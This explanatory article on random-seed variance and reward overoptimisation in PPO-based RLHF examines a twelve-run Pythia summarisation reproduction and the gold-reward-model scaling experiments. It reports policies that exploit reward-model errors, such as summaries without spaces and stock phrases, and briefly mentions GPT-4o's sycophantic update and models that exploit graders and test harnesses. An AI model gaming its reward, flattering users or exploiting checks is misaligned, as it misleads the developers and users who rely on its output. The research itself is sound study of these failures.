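# Seed variance and overoptimised runs in PPO-based RLHF

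## How PPO-based RLHF works and what a random seed changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for good output but people can tell which of two answers is better, as with summaries or chat replies. The method turns these comparisons into a numerical score, then trains the model to write text that scores highly. Many developers have done this last step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

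PPO-based RLHF uses random numbers at many points in training. A seed is the number that initialises the training program's random number generators and determines the sequence they produce. A run is one complete execution of a training recipe with one seed, and seed variance is the spread in results between runs that differ only in their seed. This spread can be wide enough that the same code and data produce a good model in one run and a useless one in another, and the useless model may have the higher training score.

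### The three stages

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied RLHF to short summaries of Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly rebuilt that work with the Pythia family of models. Both start from a pretrained language model, which can continue a text but has no particular skill at summarising. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train this model further on demonstrations to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The demonstrations in the rebuild were 116,722 posts with human-written summaries. The result is called the SFT model.

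People then read two summaries of the same post and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It begins as a copy of the SFT model with one new layer on top, the reward head, which outputs a single number. For a post x, a chosen summary y_c and a rejected summary y_r, training minimises the pairwise loss

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, E is the average over all comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If both summaries score the same, the predicted chance that people prefer y_c is one half. If y_c scores one point higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and at three points it is 95 per cent. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero, and the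 shifted score is the learned reward.

In the last stage a copy of the SFT model becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. PPO does not maximise the learned reward alone. It maximises the penalised reward:

R = r − β·KL

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy is from the SFT model. It is computed on summaries written by the policy, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each summary to the SFT model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Both teams used β = 0.05, so a policy 20 nats from the SFT model loses one point of reward. A one-point lead in reward corresponds to a predicted 73 per cent preference, compared with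 50 per cent for equal scores. A drift of 20 nats therefore improves PPO's objective whenever it raises the reward by more than one point.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages exploration and makes the policy less likely to settle on one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's text close to the reward model's training data, where the scores are somewhat reliable.

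### Advantage, value model and clipping

The reward model scores a summary only once, at its end, although some of its dozens of tokens contribute more to the score than others. PPO therefore uses another network, the value model (also called the critic), to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward the summary received minus the value model's prediction. Suppose the prediction halfway through a summary is 1.0 and the final reward is 1.6. The next token then has an advantage of 0.6, so PPO makes it more likely in that context. A negative advantage would make it less likely. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this simplest version of the advantage as A = G − V(s), where G is the reward received and V(s) is the prediction. Practical implementations usually also include the value model's later predictions in the calculation.

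Clipping deals with a different difficulty. In the setup of Huang and colleagues the policy writes a batch of 512 summaries and PPO passes over that batch four times. With each pass the policy changes, and the batch becomes a poorer guide to what the new policy would write. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximise

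min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

With ε = 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy that generated the current batch, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move over a whole run. A run of one million summaries contains nearly 2,000 batches, and many small updates in one direction can take the policy far from the SFT model. Only the KL penalty acts on that total distance, and a high enough learned reward can outweigh the penalty.

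### Overoptimised policies and other failures

A policy is overoptimised when its learned reward has risen but its quality by an independent standard has fallen. Stiennon and colleagues observed this after training policies against an early reward model with penalties of varying strength and asking people to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Later experiments, which used a large reward model instead of human judges, measured the same rise and fall in more detail. Two of Huang and colleagues' four runs with their smallest model ended up overoptimised.

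Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy can earn high scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what people want. Lambert's example from a deployed model is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model endorse nearly anything a user wrote. The update did well on offline benchmarks and users in trials preferred it, although expert testers had remarked that it felt off. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

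In some runs, the model never learns, and its reward stays about where it began. Pan and colleagues used GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model, to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The model's best success rate was 15.6 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent before reinforcement learning.

In other runs the reward itself collapses. When Schulman and colleagues removed clipping and put no penalty in its place, the average score over seven simulated robotics tasks was −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was negative because on one task, a running robot, the trained policy did far worse than random movement. A bad value model can do similar damage. When Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output of a well-trained value model, performance fell steadily as the noise grew and collapsed completely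 at the highest noise level.

A developer can see a flat or collapsing reward in the training log, but an overoptimised run has a reward curve that looks like a successful run's. A developer who ranks runs by penalised reward may well choose the overoptimised one.

### What the seed sets at each stage

Supervised fine-tuning usually adds no new weights to the pretrained model, so the seed mainly sets the order of the demonstrations. Some developers train only small added matrices, called adapters, and the seed then also sets the adapters' starting values, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026). Dropout, which disables parts of a network at random during training, would also depend on the seed, but Huang and colleagues switch it off at all three stages because it would distort the probability ratios that PPO uses.

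The reward head has no pretrained weights, so the program uses the seed to draw them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the width of the model. For a width of 2,048, the standard deviation is about 0.022. The seed also sets the order of the human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that both affect the result, so they tried between three and ten seeds and kept the reward model that did best on validation data. Because they trained their policies against these selected reward models, we can't tell from their results how an arbitrary seed would have fared.

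In the PPO stage, the seed affects the order of the prompts and, more importantly, the responses. The policy samples each token according to its probabilities, so two runs with different seeds produce different summaries even from the same weights and prompt. PPO then trains the policy on these sampled responses, whereas supervised training uses a fixed set of examples. If one run produces a phrase that the reward model scores too highly, PPO makes that phrase more common in later batches, while another run may never produce it. A trivial random difference could plausibly lead to two very different policies this way, but we can't tell from the mechanism alone how often it does.

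Minibatch order matters less. Many implementations split each batch into minibatches and reshuffle before every pass, so the seed determines which responses share an update. Huang and colleagues treat the whole batch as one minibatch, so shuffling has almost no effect. The reward model's seed affects their PPO stage in two ways, through the rewards and through the value model, which starts as a copy of the reward model.

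A single reported seed can also determine the seeds of several random number generators. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's earlier RLHF code, the original program gave each of its eight GPU processes a different seed, computed from the user's. With the same user seed on four GPUs instead of eight, the policy would sample different responses.

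The description "we used four seeds" is incomplete without saying which training stages were repeated for each seed. Huang and colleagues list a separate SFT model, reward model and PPO policy for each of their four seeds, so a difference between two of their policies may come from any of the three stages. Another study might keep the SFT model and reward model fixed and repeat only PPO, in which case its reported seed variance would cover only the PPO stage.

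### Differences that remain under a fixed seed

Repeating a run with the same seed does not guarantee the same model. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and a GPU splits long sums into parts whose order depends on the hardware and software. *Verde* (2025) describes such discrepancies even between GPUs from one manufacturer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, but a change in batch size can alter the order of the arithmetic. Deterministic settings can make training repeatable on one platform with one software release, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cautions that developers generally cannot get exact agreement across GPU designs or software versions.

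Most of these differences are tiny. When Huang and colleagues padded their inputs on the left instead of the right, the average score from their largest reward model moved by about 0.0005. Tiny differences can still matter in a process that uses its own output as input. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that when two tokens have nearly equal probability, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The rest of the response then changes too. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to vastly different trained models.

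Software can make a much larger difference than rounding. Hugging Face compared PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, with the same nominal settings. Early in training, PyTorch's version had moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's, measured by approximate KL. With a larger model, the KL spiked to 17.5 nats in one seed.

### Variation between runs, responses and prompts

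In this literature, "noise" can mean three kinds of variation. The first is variation between training runs, which is seed variance. The second is variation between the responses that one trained model gives to the same prompt. The third is variation between sets of evaluation prompts, since an equally good set would give a somewhat different score.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the last two with the law of total variance. If A(x, e) is a model's score on prompt x with sampling randomness e, then

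Var(A) = Var_x( E_e[A] ) + E_x( Var_e[A] )

The first term on the right is the variance due to prompts, and the second is the variance due to sampled responses. Averaging many responses to each prompt shrinks the second term but not the first. Wang also counts training seeds as a source of the second kind of variance. For RLHF it seems better to separate seed variance from response variance, because sampling more responses from one policy doesn't show what another seed would have produced. Conversely, if a team tests ten runs on the same prompts, the spread between runs doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of prompts.

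A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its response to a reference response. With a win rate near 50 per cent over 1,000 prompts, one response each, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. This standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, so a second run of the same recipe could produce a policy whose win rate differs by 20 points.

How much results vary between training runs, relative to other sources of variation, depends on the recipe, and recent work outside PPO-based RLHF gives no constant ratio. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* puts training variance at roughly twice the sampling noise that authors usually quote. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the two are of the same order on competition mathematics, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs and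 0.2 to 1.2 points when fixed models answer again with new sampling seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows much greater sensitivity to the seed in a comparison of two reward objectives with three reinforcement-learning seeds each. One objective scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on the main behavioural measure, so even the sign of the effect depended on the seed. Three runs are too few for a good estimate of spread in any of these cases, but they are enough to show that a single run can mislead.

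A model's score also varies from one checkpoint to the next within a run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages the last few checkpoints of each run before computing the standard deviation between runs, so that this variation is not mistaken for seed variance.

### PPO with a learned reward in 2026

PPO with a learned reward is now one option among several. GRPO and similar methods drop the value model and instead sample a group of responses to one prompt and judge each against the group's average. According to *PS-PPO* (2026), they drop it because it takes memory and compute and because training is sensitive to its errors. However, Pan and colleagues found that PPO did much better than GRPO on three interactive tasks and only slightly worse on mathematics. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes work that repairs the value model instead of removing it, and *EasyPPO* (2026) takes the same approach.

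For mathematics and similar tasks, many developers have also replaced the learned reward with an automatic check of the answer. This removes the reward head and its random weights, but it requires a reference answer for every training prompt, and prompts that ask for a summary or advice don't have one. Rewards can still be misleading, and Lambert reports models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. Sampled responses and data order stay random under all of these methods.

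## A twelve-run reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work

The reproduction that Huang and colleagues released in March 2024 is the clearest published case of one PPO recipe producing both good and useless policies. They ran the whole pipeline with four seeds for each of three Pythia model sizes, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. The two 1B runs that finished with the highest penalised reward produced summaries that a judge preferred to human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time.

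These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so their failure rate doesn't carry over to current systems. The study is still worth examining closely because Huang and colleagues published the failed runs along with the successful ones and released logs and checkpoints for each seed.

### Design of the runs

Other open-source groups had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF results. Huang and colleagues blame long training times, tasks that are hard to evaluate, and small implementation details that affect training stability. They chose summarisation because bad summaries are fairly easy to recognise and short texts make training quick.

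Each run first trained the SFT model with one pass over the human-written summaries, then trained the reward model with one pass over 92,858 human comparisons. PPO then trained the policy on one million sampled summaries, using each post eight or nine times.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 3 × 10⁻⁶ at every stage and model size, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate separately at each stage. A fixed rate makes the recipe easier to repeat and prevents anyone from picking a rate that happened to work with a particular seed, but it may suit some model sizes better than others.

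The team also copied OpenAI's method of controlling summary length. The policy always generates 53 tokens, and the program cuts the text at the first end-of-text marker. The reward model's score is valid only at that marker, because its training loss applied only there. A response without the marker gets a fixed score of −1. This penalty is fairly mild, since the human reference summaries score zero on average, but it pushes the policy to finish its summary within the limit.

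Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge the final policies. For each post, it compared the policy's summary with one written by a person and picked the better one for accuracy, coverage and coherence. They randomised the order of the two summaries because such judges can favour one position. People made these comparisons in the original project, described in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, so the two projects' win rates are not on the same scale.

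### High rewards and run-together words

Most of the results were encouraging. Win rates rose with model size, and the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80 per cent of its comparisons. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also outperformed the 1.3B model OpenAI released from its own project.

The two failed 1B runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. Huang and colleagues state these two KL values in their text but only plot the other runs' KL and win rates, with the underlying numbers in the public training logs. They report that both failed runs had a higher penalised reward than the others, and remark that nothing was wrong with them from an optimisation point of view.

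The summaries were plainly wrong because the policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia(atleastonce),anditreallyhurtsme". With the spaces put back, the sample reads as an ordinary request for advice from someone whose friend has blocked them, so the policy had kept some ability to write about a post's subject.

Leaving out the spaces between words also helps explain the high KL. In Pythia's vocabulary, the usual token for a word in the middle of a sentence includes the space before it. After "best", the SFT model would give most of its probability to tokens that begin with a space, so "friend" without one would have a low probability. The policy picks such tokens at nearly every word. A summary has at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 50 means an average of at least 0.94 nats per token, and a KL of 85 means at least 1.6. At 50 nats,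 a typical summary from the policy is about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model.

Huang and colleagues don't explain why the reward model scored such text so highly. Its training comparisons presumably included few or no run-together summaries, so it would not have learned to score them low. Its high scores would then be a by-product of what it had learned about ordinary summaries.

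Some readable summaries from a 1B policy also had faults. In one post, the writer's mother wakes them with a loud television and refuses to turn it down, so the writer takes revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" with enough bass to shake the walls. The policy's summary attributes the wall-shaking noise to the mother and omits the revenge. The 6.9B reward model gave this summary 1.33, about the same as the human reference (1.34) and more than five points above the SFT model's summary (−3.99). By the formula that converts score differences into probabilities, people should prefer the policy's summary to the SFT model's more than 99 per cent of the time. They might well prefer it, since the SFT model's summary is also muddled, but it is harder to justify scoring the policy's summary almost as high as the accurate human reference.

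### What the KL penalty cost

At β = 0.05, the penalties on the two failed runs were

0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and 0.05 × 85 = 4.25

points of reward. To judge whether these are large, we can compare them with the scores that the 1B reward models gave to summaries in the validation data. Those scores had a standard deviation of 1.66 (averaged over the four seeds), so the penalties came to about 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations.

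That looks like a lot, but the reward model's range was wide enough to offset it. The mean validation score was 2.11 and the highest averaged 8.27, a gap of more than six points. A policy whose typical summary scored 4.25 points above the mean would still score below the best summaries already in the data.

Suppose, for illustration, that a readable run ended 15 nats from the SFT model and so incurred a penalty of 0.75. The run at 85 nats would then need a learned reward at least 3.5 points higher to outrank it. Under the reward model's formula, a 3.5-point lead means that people would choose the failed run's summaries 97 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models' confidence was unreliable even on validation data. Accuracy rose with the gap between two scores but didn't follow the formula closely.

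The objective favours large departures from the SFT model more strongly than the word "penalty" suggests. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here π_SFT is the probability the SFT model assigns to summary y of post x, and π* is the probability under the best possible policy. Huang and colleagues rearrange this relation to recover rewards from models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. With β = 0.05, the exponent is 20 times the score. If one summary scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as large under the best possible policy as under the SFT model.

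So a policy at 85 nats may be closer to the maximum of the objective than one whose summaries remained readable, and it has not necessarily gone past that maximum. If so, the readable runs stayed readable partly because PPO had not optimised them as far, either because their updates led elsewhere or because training ended first. We can't confirm this from the final results, but it fits the higher penalised rewards of the failed runs.

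Adjusting the penalty coefficient β during training might have stopped the drift. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, original implementations of PPO for language models did this to keep the KL near a target, whereas most modern implementations keep β fixed. With this adjustment, β would have risen as the two runs passed the target. The policies would probably have stayed closer to the SFT model, though a policy can also get worse while its KL stays modest.

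The scale of the reward matters too, because β sets the penalty in reward points per nat of KL divergence. If a reward model's scores are more spread out, the same β restrains the policy less. One standard deviation of validation score offsets the penalty for 33 nats at 1B, 27 nats at 2.8B and 38 nats at 6.9B. By this measure the penalty was weakest at 6.9B, but Huang and colleagues describe no overoptimised run there, so the scale of the scores can't by itself explain why the failures occurred at 1B. It doesn't easily explain the difference between 1B seeds either, since their standard deviations differed by only about 5 per cent.

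### What the reward models' validation scores could warn of

Before PPO begins, developers usually check whether a reward model is safe to optimise by measuring its validation accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the summary that people preferred. The figures below are means over four seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds where Huang and colleagues report it.

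| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit posts | 0.628 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.003 | 0.689 ± 0.004 |
| Accuracy on news articles | 0.627 ± 0.013 | 0.665 ± 0.010 | 0.686 ± 0.003 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.657 ± 0.086 | 1.361 ± 0.206 | 1.912 ± 0.078 |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 0.4 | 0.726 | 0.767 |
| Overoptimised policies reported | 2 of 4 | none | none |

The four 1B reward models had almost identical accuracy on Reddit posts, but two of them led to useless policies. Stiennon and colleagues picked their reward model by best validation score. Doing the same here would have meant choosing on a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

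Accuracy and PPO depend on different parts of a reward model's behaviour. Accuracy is an average over existing summaries. OpenAI's validation set was broad, with 241 different pairings of summary sources compared with 47 in the training set, but every summary in it came from a person or an earlier model. PPO searches for new text with the highest score it can find. Suppose one validation pair in 10,000 contained a run-together summary and the reward model got every such pair wrong. Its accuracy would fall by only 0.0001, but a policy could still learn to rely entirely on that error.

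Accuracy also varied widely within the validation set. OpenAI collected the comparisons in batches, and the 1B reward models' accuracy ranged from 0.508 on one batch, about the same as guessing, to 0.771 on another. The 6.9B models reached 0.653 on the batch where the 1B models scored 0.508. A reward model with an average accuracy of 0.628 can therefore have learned almost nothing about some kinds of comparison.

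Differences between seeds are clearer on news articles, which none of the reward models had trained on. The 1B models' average accuracy was as good there as on Reddit posts, but the standard deviation between seeds was about six times as large (0.013 compared with 0.002). It reached 0.139 on news comparisons that people had marked with a confidence of 2 on a nine-point scale. Some of this variation is probably due to small numbers of comparisons. Still, reward models that seem interchangeable on familiar text can differ on unfamiliar text, and an overoptimised policy produces very unfamiliar text. Huang and colleagues don't match the news results to how individual policies turned out, so we don't know whether those results could have identified the two failed runs.

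The model sizes differ much more in their agreement with GPT-3.5 than in their accuracy. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between the same pairs of summaries as the reward models. The 1B models agreed with it only about 40 per cent of the time, and the reported gap of 0.353 from the 2.8B models implies a figure nearer 37 per cent. Random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. The 1B models had therefore learned preferences that tended to oppose GPT-3.5's, even though they matched people's choices on 63 per cent of validation pairs. If the 1B and 2.8B agreement figures come from the same pairs, the two sizes must have disagreed with each other on at least 35 per cent of them.

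The 1B reward models' low agreement with GPT-3.5 doesn't establish that checking it would have predicted the failures, for two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 also judged the final policies, so a policy trained to score well on a reward model that disagrees with GPT-3.5 would be expected to get poor ratings from it, whether or not people disliked the summaries. The failures were real, since run-together words are bad by almost any standard, but the low agreement was not independent evidence of them. Second, the 0.4 figure is an average over the four 1B seeds, only two of which led to the reported failures. At most it shows that the 1B recipe is risky, and a developer couldn't use it to decide which seeds to discard.

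### What the design cannot separate

Each seed in this study controls all three training stages, so a policy could have failed because its reward model happened to overrate text without spaces, because its SFT model was unusually likely to produce such text, or because of a few unlucky samples early in PPO. These causes may also work together, because a reward model's error does no harm unless the policy generates text that triggers it.

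With one policy for each reward model, no statistical analysis can show how much of the spread comes from each stage. Huang and colleagues list 36 released checkpoints, covering three stages, three sizes and four seeds, which would allow a direct test. A researcher could take the SFT model and reward model from a failed run and repeat only PPO with several new seeds. If most of the new runs also produced run-together text, the fault would lie in the two starting models, but if few did, chance within PPO would be the better explanation. Another test, which needs less compute, is to score the failed policies' summaries with the other seeds' reward models. If those models gave the text low scores, its high reward would come from an error specific to one seed.

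The comparison between sizes has a similar problem, because a larger policy came with larger reward, value and SFT models. The absence of reported failures at 2.8B and 6.9B might mean that larger reward models are harder to exploit, that larger policies find good summaries before strange ones, or that a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ has a different effect on a larger network. Separating these explanations would require training a 1B policy against a 6.9B reward model and a 6.9B policy against a 1B reward model, with everything else unchanged. Huang and colleagues used the 6.9B reward model to score sample summaries from 1B policies, but not to train those policies in these twelve runs.

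The number of runs is also small, so two failures in four are compatible with a wide range of failure rates. The concentration of failures at 1B is suggestive but could be luck. If two failures had fallen at random among the twelve runs, both would have landed in the 1B group about 9 per cent of the time (6 of 66 possible arrangements). Four successes at 6.9B don't rule out a failure rate of one in five, because a recipe with that rate would give four good runs about 41 per cent of the time.

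Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order, and treated each one as a reward model. DPO's validation accuracy was lower than that of ordinary reward models at all three sizes and for all four seeds. Four seeds per size are enough when they all give the same answer, because such a consistent difference is much less likely to be luck than a two-two split at a single size.

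### Later use of the recipe

The reproduction's settings reappear in later work. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), a paper on training without explicit human preferences, applied PPO to Pythia 1B on the same summarisation data, with the same learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, β of 0.05, batch size, clipping range and sampling temperature. The paper describes its hyperparameters as mostly standard and readily available, which suggests how one study's configuration becomes a default for later ones. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, also pairs Pythia 1B with this learning rate in its example PPO command, but only to check that the program runs. The command uses a dummy reward model and 10,000 responses, so it would be a poor test for overoptimisation.

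Other developers have also built on the checkpoints. The Hugging Face page for the 1B SFT model, *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__sft__tldr*, lists 19 models fine-tuned from it and nearly 2,000 downloads in a month. Teams that start PPO from this checkpoint all inherit the effects of its original seed, so agreement between their results would be weak evidence of what happens with a newly trained SFT model.

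One of the later policies is Hugging Face's *ppo_tldr*. Its developer started from the released 1B SFT model and used the same learning rate and total batch of 512 responses, but trained for three passes over the data instead of more than eight. Shorter training may lower the risk of overoptimisation. The model card lists a single seed, 42, and its sections on intended uses and evaluation data contain only a note that more information is needed. Without a win rate, a user can't tell whether seed 42 produced a good summariser or another policy that omits spaces between words.

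## Experiments that measure overoptimisation against a trusted standard

A win rate measured at the end of training can show that a policy failed, but not when it began to get worse. To find that point, researchers need to measure the policy many times over a range of KL, using a standard it never trained against. Researchers at OpenAI first used human judges as the standard, and later a large reward model. Their results suggest two possible explanations for outlier runs such as the 1B failures, and a reason larger reward models may be safer to optimise.

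### Human judgements of overoptimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues published sample summaries from a heavily optimised policy about 250 nats from the SFT model. For a post by someone who wants to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues with a complaint about long-term fitness. For a post about a broken fridge, it begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and continues with a very similar complaint. The misspelling "postponees", triple question marks and the closing plea "pls halp" each appear in several of the samples.

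These summaries still convey roughly what each post is about, as did the run-together text from Huang and colleagues' failed policies. The reward model here gave higher scores to stock phrases, while Huang and colleagues' gave higher scores to text with missing spaces, so overoptimised policies can produce quite different text.

Stiennon and colleagues also saw overoptimisation with ROUGE, an automatic score for how much wording a summary shares with a reference. They optimised it by best-of-n sampling, which generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. Strongly optimising a score that tracks quality imperfectly can therefore cause overoptimisation, even without PPO or a neural reward model.

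Human judgement is too expensive for a detailed curve. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73 per cent, so each point on a curve needs many judgements. Each point in this experiment was also a separately trained policy with its own KL penalty, and training one 6.7B policy took about 320 GPU-days. If one point lies below its neighbours, the cause could be the penalty, the seed or the sample of comparisons.

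### A large reward model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model. They generated pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these synthetic comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

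The prompts were general instructions, not posts to summarise, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the SFT model averages zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 1.5 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above the SFT model's average.

In this design the gold model is right by definition, which makes overoptimisation easy to measure but limits what the results show about human preferences. One published example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score of 0.55, although most people would presumably prefer "A sponge".

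Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. If a proxy and the gold model both overrated text without spaces, for example, the gold score could keep rising while the summaries became useless. A falling gold score therefore indicates a problem more reliably than a steady one indicates safety.

### The gold-reward curve

As PPO moves the policy away from the SFT model, the gold score rises, levels off and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted this with

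R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here R is the gold score, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are fitted coefficients. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which has the same symbol and was zero in all but one of their PPO experiments.

The peak is where the slope is zero:

dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting d* back into the formula gives a peak gold score of βd*. The score returns to zero, the SFT model's level, when β log d = α, which means d = exp(α/β) = e·d*. Because KL is the square of d, the KL at this point is e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

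Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose all its gains by about step 2,700.

For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.4. The gold score then peaks at 1.79, where d* = e^1.5, or about 4.48, which is a KL of 20 nats. It falls to 1.54 at 50 nats and 1.03 at 85 nats, and reaches zero at about 148 nats. On this curve, a policy at 85 nats has lost more than 40 per cent of the peak gain but is still better than the SFT model.

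The formula is an empirical fit and can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions with a finite slope, but these either predicted high-KL results less well or needed an extra coefficient. They tested their best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), more strictly, choosing it from data up to about 6 nats and then confirming its predictions at about 10 nats. They made no such advance prediction for PPO, though they did check how well a curve fitted at low KL extended to higher KL.

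Random error in a proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the expected gold score by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the policy gains half a point of real quality for each point of proxy score, so quality never falls. Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy's text moves away from the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects such errors. Their example is a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

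### Two explanations of an outlier run

Huang and colleagues' two failed runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. One possible explanation is that all four 1B runs followed much the same curve, and the failed runs moved further from the SFT model along it. The alternative is that the failed runs' reward models had worse curves, on which quality peaked earlier and fell faster. A modest change in β can make the curve much worse, as these values for α = 1 show.

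| KL (nats) | Gold score with β = 0.4 | Gold score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 0.16 |
| 85 | 1.03 | −1.02 |

With β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 at a KL of 7.4 nats, and beyond 55 nats the policy is worse than the SFT model. In this example, going from 20 to 85 nats on the better curve lowers the gold score by 0.76 points, and switching to the worse curve at 85 nats lowers it by another 2.05. KL distance could matter more with real coefficients.

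The final policies can't show whether the failed run did worse because it had a higher KL or because its quality was lower at the same KL, since many different curves pass through any single point. A better test would be to save checkpoints throughout each run, score them all by the same independent standard, and plot quality against KL. Distance would be the better explanation if the failed run was as good as the others at 15 nats and the others also got worse when trained on to 85 nats. If the failed run was already worse at the same KL, it was on a worse curve. Huang and colleagues' 36 checkpoints include only one policy per run, so someone would have to repeat the runs and save more often.

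Both explanations could hold for the same run. A reward model that gives very high scores to strange text has a worse curve, and those scores also move the policy further along that curve because they outweigh more of the KL penalty.

A curve may also depend on the PPO seed, not just the reward model. KL measures how far a policy has moved but not in what direction. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy raise KL without improving either score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially with little increase in KL. Two PPO runs against the same reward model could therefore reach the same KL with different quality. To measure how much the seed matters, researchers would need to plot curves for several PPO seeds for each reward model.

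### How size, data and the KL penalty affect the curve

Reward-model size had the clearest effect in Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments. They held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. A single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of their parameter count. Since the peak is at exp(α/β − 1), a small drop in β moves it far. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak gold score by about a third.

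Huang and colleagues' failures were concentrated at 1B, their smallest size, which fits this result. But the result doesn't explain why two of the four 1B runs succeeded. A smooth trend over sizes describes a typical reward model of each size, and individual seeds may lie well above or below it.

More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting more comparisons worked better than repeating the same ones. The validation loss was 0.684 after four passes over 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000, compared with 0.693 for random guessing.

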